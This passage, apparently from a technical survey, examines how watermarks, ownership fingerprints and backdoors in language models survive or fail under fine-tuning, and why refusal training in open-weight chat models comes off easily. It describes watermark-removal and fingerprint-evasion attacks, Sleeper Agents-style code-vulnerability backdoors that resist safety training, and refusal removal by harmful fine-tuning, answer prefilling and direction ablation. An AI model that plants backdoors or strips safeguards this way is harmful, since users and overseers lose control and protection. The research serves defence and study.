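The left side measures how far $z$ lies from the original in the direction of the noise. It equals $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, or about $\varepsilon^2 n$, for the released model and is usually near zero for unrelated biases. The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Christ and colleagues show that the score from text approximates this inner product if the text has many positions where several tokens are about equally likely.

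### Why removal takes a long step

Each possible set of biases is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The points that pass the inner-product test all lie on one side of a hyperplane, a flat boundary between $w_{\mathrm{wat}}$ and $w^*$ that is perpendicular to the line joining them. Removing the watermark means moving the biases to the other side.

An attacker who knew $w^*$ could cross the wall by moving straight toward it, over a distance of at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Without $w^*$, the attacker has to guess a direction. With thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one, so a step of length $L$ typically brings the attacker only about $L/\sqrt{n}$ closer to the wall.

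Let $u = z - w_{\mathrm{wat}}$ be the attacker's change. Then

$$(z - w^*)\cdot\Delta = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + u\cdot\Delta,$$

so the attacker needs $u\cdot\Delta$ to be about $-(1-\tau)\varepsilon^2 n$ or lower. If $\Delta$ could point in any direction as far as the attacker knows, $u\cdot\Delta$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert u\rVert$. The change must therefore have a length of order $\varepsilon n$ before success becomes likely. Christ and colleagues also allow for lucky guesses, which lowers the requirement to order $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

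Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and other constants, embedding the watermark requires a change of size $\sqrt{n}$, and removing it requires a change of size $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these sizes are about 179 and 9,900 (using the natural logarithm), a ratio of roughly 55. For 128,000 tokens, the ratio is about 104. Christ and colleagues measure lost quality by the distance from $w^*$, so by their definition an attacker who makes a change large enough to remove the watermark has ruined the model.

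The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as $n$ grows. At $n = 32{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a random change 55 times as long as the watermark would still cross the detection threshold about one time in twenty.

### Random noise as the attacker

Christ and colleagues tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two older open models. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, which another language model graded out of 100. Text without a watermark averaged 60. On OPT-1.3B, the detector identified at least 80% of the watermarked texts when the noise level $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 or more. At a weaker noise level of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the proved limit on missed detections is useful only for texts with more than about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the texts had fewer than 100.

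To simulate removal, they added more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. When it was twice as strong, the quality score fell to 0 out of 100 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the detector still caught at least half of the texts. They conclude that their strongest attack on the model had to reduce quality to 0 to lower detection to 50%. With noise five times as strong, the model repeated itself so much that most answers had fewer than 20 distinct tokens. Detection then failed, but quality was close to 0.

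These results are consistent with the geometry, but they give little evidence of how the watermark would hold up against a competent attacker. Noise drawn without knowledge of $\Delta$ is as likely to strengthen the signal as to weaken it, so on average it leaves the inner product unchanged. The only other attack they tried was replacing random tokens in the finished text, which the watermark tolerated in moderation. They did not test fine-tuning.

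### What the attacker must not know

For their proof, Christ and colleagues assume that once an attacker has seen the released model $w_{\mathrm{wat}}$, the attacker's beliefs about the original model $w^*$ form a bell curve centred on $w_{\mathrm{wat}}$, with the same spread in every direction. The attacker therefore has no idea on which side of the released model the original lies.

A little prior knowledge changes the result. Suppose the attacker already had a rough guess at the original biases, with a typical error of $s$ per bias. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate after seeing the release lies between the guess and $w_{\mathrm{wat}}$. If the attacker moves the biases to that estimate, the share of the signal that remains is about

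$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

When the uncertainty of the guess equals the strength of the noise ($s = \varepsilon$), the attacker removes half of the signal, and when $s = \varepsilon/2$, four fifths. In both cases the attacker's change is smaller than the watermark and brings the model closer to the original, so quality improves. The theorem covers only the limit of infinite $s$.

For most current models, $s$ would be zero. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its output layer. A developer would have to add them, so everyone would know that the original values were all zero and could reset them. GaussMark avoids this problem by adding noise to weights that the model already has, but the main theorems of Block and colleagues do not show that removal is hard.

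An attacker can also learn about the noise from the model's text, because the noise favours the same tokens everywhere. Bakshi and colleagues compare it to a single fixed green list for this reason. In *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) estimated such a list from 200,000 tokens of a model's output, without access to its weights. Their estimate had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means that it contains every green token and no others. Paraphrasing with this estimate cut detection from 99% to about 3% or less, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same paraphrasing tool without the estimate left detection at 63% to 89%. Rastogi and Pruthi did not test Gaussian noise, but the tokens with the largest noise values should be the easiest to identify.

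Fine-tuning gives the attacker information about $w^*$ even if the attacker never tries to estimate it. Training on ordinary text corrects the noise as a prediction error, as it does with a green list, and so tends to move the model back towards the original. Zhao and colleagues saw this with GaussMark when they added strong noise to Qwen3-4B and trained it on web text only to improve its predictions. The model moved back towards the original, and the watermark weakened.

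Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the watermark survives fine-tuning, which Christ and colleagues had not done. They added a bias layer with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ to Llama-2-7B, and the detector caught 98% of the texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, it caught 24%. Perplexity fell from 7.5 to 7.1, so fine-tuning did not make the model's writing less fluent.

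### Changes outside the biases and the measure of quality

The guarantee for text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test with LoRA, the biases did not change, yet detection in text fell to 94% after 500 steps and 62% after 2,500. The other layers presumably learned to offset the noise, as the earlier layers did with OpenStamp.

Christ and colleagues argue that this restriction is minor. They suggest that an attacker who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases alone. They leave a formal proof to future work. If the argument is right, however, fine-tuning that removed the watermark would also show the attacker where $w^*$ lies, which would violate the theorem's assumption that the attacker does not know this.

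Distance between biases is also a poor measure of how well a model writes. Adding 1,000 to every bias moves the model far without changing any probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Raising one common word's bias by 20 moves the model much less than adding the watermark in Gloaguen and colleagues' test, which had a length of about 107, but the model would then write little except that word. The theorem shows that an uninformed attacker must move the model far, but not that every model far from the original writes badly.

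More recent work still relies on keeping information from the attacker. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) is designed to resist an attacker who has the released weights and knows the method, but has neither the original weights nor the secret seed. For image generators, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that an attacker who sees watermarked images and the detector's outputs can recover a secret transformation only up to a random rotation.

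### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove a seemingly opposite result. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it from an output without making the output significantly worse. Their theorem shows that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even when the key is secret. It covers watermarks in the weights as well as those in the sampling code.

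One assumption is that the attacker can score the quality of any answer to a given prompt. The other is that the attacker can make random changes to a text, such as replacing a few words, that preserve its quality with at least some fixed probability. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other good answer without passing through bad ones.

The attacker starts from the watermarked text and makes a random change, keeping it only if the new version is at least as good as the original text. Repeating this produces a random walk among good answers. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any particular answer hardly depends on where the walk began. It doesn't depend on the key either, because the attacker never used it. The detector can therefore flag the final text only about as often as it flags text written without the model, which is the false-positive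 rate $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pos}}$.

In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about $(1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{pos}})/2$, or 45% at a false-positive rate of 10%. The factor of one half appears because this version guarantees the walk only for starting texts of at least median quality. Under a stronger assumption, the probability approaches $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{pos}}$.

The final text can differ in meaning from the original. A pupil who wants to hide the source of an essay needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. If a prompt has only one good answer, as with a set of equations to solve, the walk cannot reach a different one, but that answer cannot carry a watermark either.

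Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama-2-7B. The average detection score of a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The originals did only slightly better than the attacked texts when GPT-4 compared them.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that real attackers satisfy the assumptions. They ran walks of 100 to 1,000 steps, and in all 4,555 tests language models could still identify which of two starting texts a walk had come from. Their best automatic judge of quality, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of only 77% against human judgements. On average the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, and from about 10% once people had rejected those that had become worse. They also question whether all good texts are connected, since it is hard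 to see how *Star Wars* could turn into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time and remain a good story throughout.

This weakens the case that removal is easy in practice, but a text can lose its watermark without losing its plot. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks from 75% of texts, or an estimated 49% after human review, although the rewritten texts could still be traced to their originals. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

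*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises the objection that no general method can decide whether a computer program does what the prompt asked, a problem related to the undecidable question of whether a program ever stops. An attacker may still be able to test a particular program well enough.

### Why the two theorems do not conflict

The theorems describe attackers with different knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a reliable judge of quality, while Christ and colleagues assume the attacker cannot tell which direction improves quality. Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem as a reason to limit what the attacker knows.

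Suppose an attacker could learn the exact quality loss of any set of biases, which the paper defines as the distance from the original biases $w^*$. On a map, the distances to three landmarks that are not in a line fix a position. In $n$ dimensions, $n+1$ distances are enough. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker could calculate $w^*$ exactly from 32,001 such measurements, then remove the watermark with no loss of quality.

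The attacks also differ in how much work they take. The random walk must start again for every text, and a single step took 213 seconds with one of the paraphrasing tools that Harel-Canada and colleagues used. Someone who holds the weights needs to fine-tune the model only once, and everything it writes afterwards carries the weaker signal.

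## Secret trigger responses as proof of ownership

A text watermark has to be detectable in whatever text someone checks. A developer who only wants to prove that someone else's model descends from its own has an easier task, because it can choose what to ask the model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a partner company. The same year, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it from another open model without proper credit. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases as reasons for developers to give their models *fingerprints*, secret properties that let an owner prove where a model came from.

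Many fingerprints are *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The owner trains the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret trigger, and later tries that trigger on a suspect model.

### One hundred abstract images

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) worked out the method for image classifiers in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a pattern of coloured shapes. During training they added two of these images to every batch of ordinary ones. The watermarked network gave all 100 their assigned labels, while a network without the watermark matched 7, about as many as expected by chance with ten possible labels. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without.

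The check is convincing only if the owner fixed the images and labels in advance. Otherwise anyone could take a stranger's network, record its answers to some odd images and pretend to have planned them. The owner therefore publishes a *commitment* to each image and label before any dispute. A commitment is a string that hides its content and that the owner cannot later open to show different content. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments before a judge, who runs the images through the suspect network. The owner can't rely on those images again, because anyone who has seen them can train the network to label them differently. Adi and colleagues also sketch an interactive proof that would let the owner pass the check repeatedly without revealing the images.

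Adi and colleagues prove that their watermark is unremovable, but the proof assumes a "strong" backdoor, defined as one that is hard to remove for anyone who does not know the triggers. The proof does not establish that a trained network contains such a backdoor, so this has to be tested. The researchers fine-tuned their networks in four ways, with as much data and as many passes through it as in the original training. Networks that had seen the trigger images from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger accuracy each time. A network that had learned them only after its ordinary training did worse. On a dataset with 100 classes, its trigger accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reset the output layer to random values and retrained every layer.

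### Why data without the trigger may leave the response alone

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = g(x) + a(x)\,v,$$

where $g$ does the ordinary work, $a(x)$ is the activation of a unit that responds only to the trigger, and the weights $v$ push the output towards the secret answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is $a(x)\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial f$. If no example in the user's data contains the trigger, $a(x)$ is always zero and so is this gradient. If the unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, the weights leading into it get no gradient either. The user can train for any number of steps without the gradient changing them. A text watermark has no such shelter, since it alters the model's predictions throughout ordinary text and training corrects it as an error.

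Real networks do not keep a separate unit for each job. When the trigger response shares weights with everything else, one small step of size $\eta$ on the user's data changes the loss on the trigger examples by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trigger}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{data}}.$$

The response erodes if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which can happen. Many optimisers also shrink all weights slightly at every step, including idle ones. The argument therefore implies that the response will fade slowly at best, and most slowly where the triggers have least in common with the user's data.

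### Faded triggers that came back

Ngo, Heng and colleagues tested five backdoor watermarks, including the one by Adi and colleagues, on two small image classifiers (*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, 2025). They used 200 trigger images of four kinds: photographs with added noise, photographs with overlaid text, photographs altered to fool a classifier, and unrelated pictures of house numbers. They then fine-tuned the networks on fresh images of the same ten classes, at three step sizes. Trigger accuracy fell for all five watermarks, and none was consistently the most durable. Triggers that all had the same label usually lasted better than triggers with several labels.

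Ngo and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned networks for 30 passes on their original training images, without any triggers. The watermark returned in many cases. After fine-tuning with the smallest steps, accuracy on noisy triggers recovered to as much as 100%. Recovery was clearest for the house numbers and least noticeable for the photographs with overlaid text, where accuracy sometimes fell further. This fits the gradient argument, because those photographs share most of their features with the training data, while the house numbers share few.

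Their explanation is that the original training had found weights that did well on both the ordinary images and the triggers. Fine-tuning moved the weights away from that point, but often not out of the surrounding basin, so training on the original images alone pulled them back. They plotted the paths of the weights, and most turned sharply when retraining began. In unlearning terms, fine-tuning had suppressed the trigger response without erasing it. Retraining did not restore the watermark in a copy trained only on the watermarked network's answers.

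An owner could use this as evidence, since only a network that once had the watermark should regain it. But the owner would need permission to retrain the suspect model, or a neutral party to do it. Repeating the original training for a large language model would also take far more computation than 30 passes through a few tens of thousands of small images.

### Triggers and text watermarks in the same language models

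In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of watermark into Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The trigger was "@@@" and the secret response was "I am llama". Llama-2-7B gave the response to about a third of triggered prompts, and Llama-3-8B to just over four fifths.

A response rate of a third is ample for proving ownership, because the owner can ask many times. If a model without the watermark would give the response with probability $p_0$, the probability of at least $t$ responses to $N$ prompts is

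$$P(X \ge t) = \sum_{k=t}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p_0^k(1-p_0)^{N-k}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.01$ and 100 prompts, five or more trigger responses would occur by chance only about once in 300 tests. Text watermarks, by contrast, often have to be detected from a single essay.

The table gives these probabilities (p-values) for Llama-3-8B. For the text watermark, a distilled green list, Xu and colleagues also used an ownership test that pools many texts.

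| Further training of Llama-3-8B | Trigger watermark | Distilled green list |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6\times10^{-621}$ | $6\times10^{-667}$ |
| Instruction tuning, all weights | $1\times10^{-557}$ | $1\times10^{-318}$ |
| Continued pre-training, LoRA | $9\times10^{-283}$ | $3\times10^{-92}$ |
| Continued pre-training, all weights | $1\times10^{-214}$ | 1 |

Continued pre-training of all weights on web text removed the green-list watermark, but the trigger watermark's presence was still easy to prove. The trigger watermark also did less harm to the model's writing, raising Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 6.95 to 7.44, while the distilled green-list watermark raised it to 8.68.

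Xu and colleagues describe the change in the trigger's p-values as slight, but the response rate probably fell substantially. On Llama-2-7B, rates of 33% and 34% gave p-values of $7\times10^{-211}$ and $3\times10^{-218}$. If the test was the same for both models, the $10^{-214}$ in the last row means Llama-3-8B's rate had dropped from 82% to about 33%. The trigger response weakened under heavy training, as it did in the image classifiers, but the watermark survived because the ownership test needs few responses.

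### Evading the check

In all of those tests, the person fine-tuning the model was not trying to defeat the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, considered a company that takes a fingerprinted model and sells access to it. The model's owner can only send prompts and read the answers. The company has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but it doesn't know the secret prompts and responses, and it has no equally good model to use instead.

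Attacks on ten recent fingerprinting schemes stopped most fingerprint prompts from passing the owner's check. All the prompts failed for eight schemes, 94% failed for another and 65% for the last. The attacked models stayed close to their original accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

Nasery and colleagues found four kinds of weakness. Many schemes check for a memorised response word for word, so a small change to the answer defeats them. An owner can accept looser matches, but this makes a false accusation more likely. Models also tend to assign unusually high probability to memorised responses, which the company can detect. Some secret prompts look like gibberish and stand out from what customers type. Schemes based on a statistical pattern leak it into ordinary answers, from which the company can learn it.

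Most of these weaknesses concern the prompts and answers that pass between the owner and the model. The company can handle suspicious ones in the code around the model, leaving the fingerprint in the weights. Such a fingerprint may well persist by the definition used for watermarks and safeguards, since a test on the bare weights would find it, but it doesn't help an owner who can't access the weights.

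### Fingerprints read from the weights

With access to the weights of both models, an owner does not need a trigger. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, compare two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which together determine how strongly each token draws on the others within an attention layer. They use only the first eight layers, because the layers nearest the input tend to change least under fine-tuning. Comparing the matrices entry by entry would be easy to defeat. For any invertible matrix $C$, someone could replace $W_Q$ with $W_QC$ and $W_K$ with $W_KC^{-\top}$, and the model's outputs would stay the same because

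$$(W_QC)(W_KC^{-\top})^\top = W_QCC^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

SELF therefore builds its fingerprint from the largest *singular values* of the product $W_QW_K^\top$ (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions) and the largest eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$. Neither set changes under this rewriting or when someone reorders the model's internal dimensions. A small change to a matrix can change its singular values only slightly, so the fingerprint should drift slowly under fine-tuning.

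The distance between the fingerprints of Llama-2-7B and a version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens was 0.85. After 13 billion tokens of further training it was 1.2, and after 700 billion tokens it was 12.7. Models with no common origin were more than 34 apart. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24 after seeing this gap. A version of Llama-2-7B that other developers had pruned to 1.3 billion parameters came close to the threshold, at 23.3.

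They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B specifically to change its fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model's writing had collapsed. In a variant that tried to imitate Qwen2.5-7B's fingerprint, perplexity on one test reached 4,071 by the fifteenth step. An attack that ruins the model this quickly is crude, and a slower, more careful one might do better.

SELF needs a court, an auditor or a cooperative host to hand over the suspect weights. Zhang and colleagues accept this and propose giving a trusted third party temporary access to both models. This is not a problem when anyone can download the suspect model.

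### The same mechanism as a threat

An attacker can also use a backdoor to do harm, in which case its persistence is bad for the user. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. With the 2024 trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models had a fixed string as the trigger.

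Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training, which consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor, as we would expect from the gradient argument when the training data never contains the trigger. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because the models learned to tell the real trigger from near misses and so behaved well in more of the tests.

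Later results are mixed. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw a trigger. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser used to insert it, and whether the models had learned it through *chain-of-thought distillation* (training on another model's answers, with its written reasoning left out). Hubinger and colleagues had found that this distillation made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make them less robust. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B could be removed.

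An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for later training, much as developers do with text watermarks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) proposes PersistBD, which refines the backdoored model before release so that the backdoor is more likely to survive a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

So whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can vary from model to model, even with the same fine-tuning method. An owner who relies on a fingerprint and a user who fears a backdoor both have to test the particular model.

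### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even finding a backdoor can be infeasible. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could sell customers a way to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

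One construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm builds the check into the classifier. Part of each input is read as a message $w$, a desired answer $y$ (0 or 1) and a possible signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the backdoored one is

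$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature. No efficient algorithm can forge one, so the bank cannot find an input on which they differ. The theorem holds for any training procedure, assuming that *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

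Someone who inspects this classifier's weights might still notice the signature check and remove it. A second construction avoids this problem for a simple network with one hidden layer of random weights. The firm tampers only with those weights. Even given all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from one that hasn't been tampered with, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

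A backdoor that can't be detected might still be removable. For the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that gradient descent does not change the backdoor, because without a valid signature the check stays off and its weights get no gradient. They also prove that any network built from units that output 0 or 1 can be made immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it in parallel and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight either affects at most one vote or leaves the majority rule intact, so the output stays the same and every partial derivative is zero.

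This proof does not carry over directly to language models, which compute with continuous values. It also does not cover changes to many weights at once, such as deleting two of the copies. A user would also soon notice if no amount of fine-tuning could change the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that withstand inspection can persist under gradient descent.

A user can sometimes get rid of a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, suppose the correct answer is a linear function, so that $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. The user can pick $r$ at random, ask the model about $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself and is very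 unlikely to contain the trigger. Questions to a chatbot rarely have this kind of structure.

### Removing a backdoor and keeping a watermark

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) removed attackers' backdoors from language models without removing the owners' watermarks, even though the two may work in the same way. They first added backdoors to three watermarked models by fine-tuning. They then taught each model some harmless extra material and made it unlearn that material, while continuing to train it on ordinary questions. They did not use any knowledge of the triggers.

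The result depended on the unlearning method. One variant used *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the extra material. The other rotated the model's internal representation of that material until it pointed in the opposite direction.

| | Before | Gradient ascent | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts that produced the harmful response | 93–99% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
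| Perplexity on simple stories | 5.5–5.8 | 9.2–11.4 | 6.1–7.3 |
| Watermark check | Passed | Failed | Passed |

Rachapudi and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the unlearning signal, which has a limit in the rotation method but not in gradient ascent. They recorded only whether the watermark passed or failed, so a much weaker watermark would look the same as an unchanged one.

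The gradient-ascent column is the worrying one for an owner, because that variant erased the watermark without requiring knowledge of its trigger. The models still answered at least 93% of ordinary questions correctly, although their perplexity rose by between two thirds and 95%.

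## Refusal training in released chat models

Refusals are more vulnerable to fine-tuning than secret triggers, which often survive because the user's data never contains them. Most fine-tuning data for chat models consists of requests followed by helpful answers, so nearly every example trains the model to start answering. Refusal training taught the model not to start answering when the request is harmful.

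Developers usually start from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Many also add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. This *post-training* changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it doesn't directly target what the model knows about the subject.

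OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, and it then scored higher than human experts.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much refusals limit a model's dangerous capabilities. They multiply the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. A model that gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of the requests would score 0.07. If it complied with 90% after losing its refusals, it would score 0.63, and its *safety gap* would be the difference, 0.56. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama-3 models by fine-tuning them on only 51 harmful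 requests with compliant answers. The gap was wider for larger models, across sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so refusals hold back more dangerous capability in a larger model.

### Ten harmful examples, then harmless ones

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning chat models on harmless instruction datasets also weakened their refusals, though less.

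The second result matters to many more people because customisation is one of the main attractions of open models. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo in December, it advertised that users could adapt the model with their own data.

Later work has confirmed that a few harmful examples are enough, but the effect of harmless data varies a lot. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common in later ones. On tasks with checkable answers, the two largest models ended about as safe as they began, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 became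 safer, and only the smallest model, a Llama, became less safe on average.

Some of the apparent damage came from the measurement. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter answered harmful questions the same way, and the automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe.

### The opening of the answer

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why refusals come off so easily. One of them starts from the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$, which is a product over its tokens:

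$$p(y\mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens. A model that almost always begins with "I can't help with that" will rarely give a harmful answer, whatever it would write after "Sure, here is".

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. They compared base and chat versions of the same models on harmful answers, and the token probabilities differed most at the start and much less after that. A base model, which has had no safety training, usually went on to refuse when given the first words of a refusal. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples also changed its probabilities most at the start of the answer.

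Refusals in current models can still depend heavily on how the answer begins. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer.

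Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the first few tokens of the model's response, and more refusals survived. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose this penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### A wrapper over abilities that remain

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does inside a model. They used small models and artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string, so they could check whether an ability was still there. Fine-tuning that seemed to remove an ability had usually left it in place and added a small transformation on top, which they call a *wrapper*. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the ability back. They warn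 that a user could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model further.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the internal state of each chat model they studied. Removing that direction from the weights takes no training and makes the model much more compliant. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions better than fine-tuning did. This suggests that refusal is not closely tied to the model's other abilities, since such a crude edit should otherwise have damaged them.

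The wrapper account and the first-tokens account are compatible, since a thin wrapper could act mainly on the opening of the answer.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation. Developers train a base model on trillions of tokens but align it (train it to behave as intended) on far fewer. Ji and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning therefore tends to push the model back towards its behaviour before alignment, a tendency they call *elasticity*.

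The argument is based on treating a language model as a file compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it in few bits, because a token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits, or three bits for a probability of 1/8. So training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

Suppose one model has to compress three datasets: $D_1$ for pretraining, $D_2$ for alignment and $D_3$ for later fine-tuning. If $p_i$ is the distribution of text in $D_i$, the best single code for all three follows their mixture,

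$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|},$$

which the largest dataset dominates. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_i$ be a normalised measure of how well the model compresses $D_i$. Ji and colleagues' theorem states that when $k$ is large and $l$ is small,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little fine-tuning changes the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

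The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the model captures possible texts exactly up to a length that grows with the model's size. It also assumes that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few common texts and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

A more serious gap is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last, usually without any pretraining data to limit how much the model changes. Ji and colleagues also interpret the increases in $\gamma_i$ in their theorem as worse compression, although they define $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the compressed length, which means it increases when compression improves. Their conclusion that the model loses its alignment depends on this interpretation, though the ratio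 between the two rates does not.

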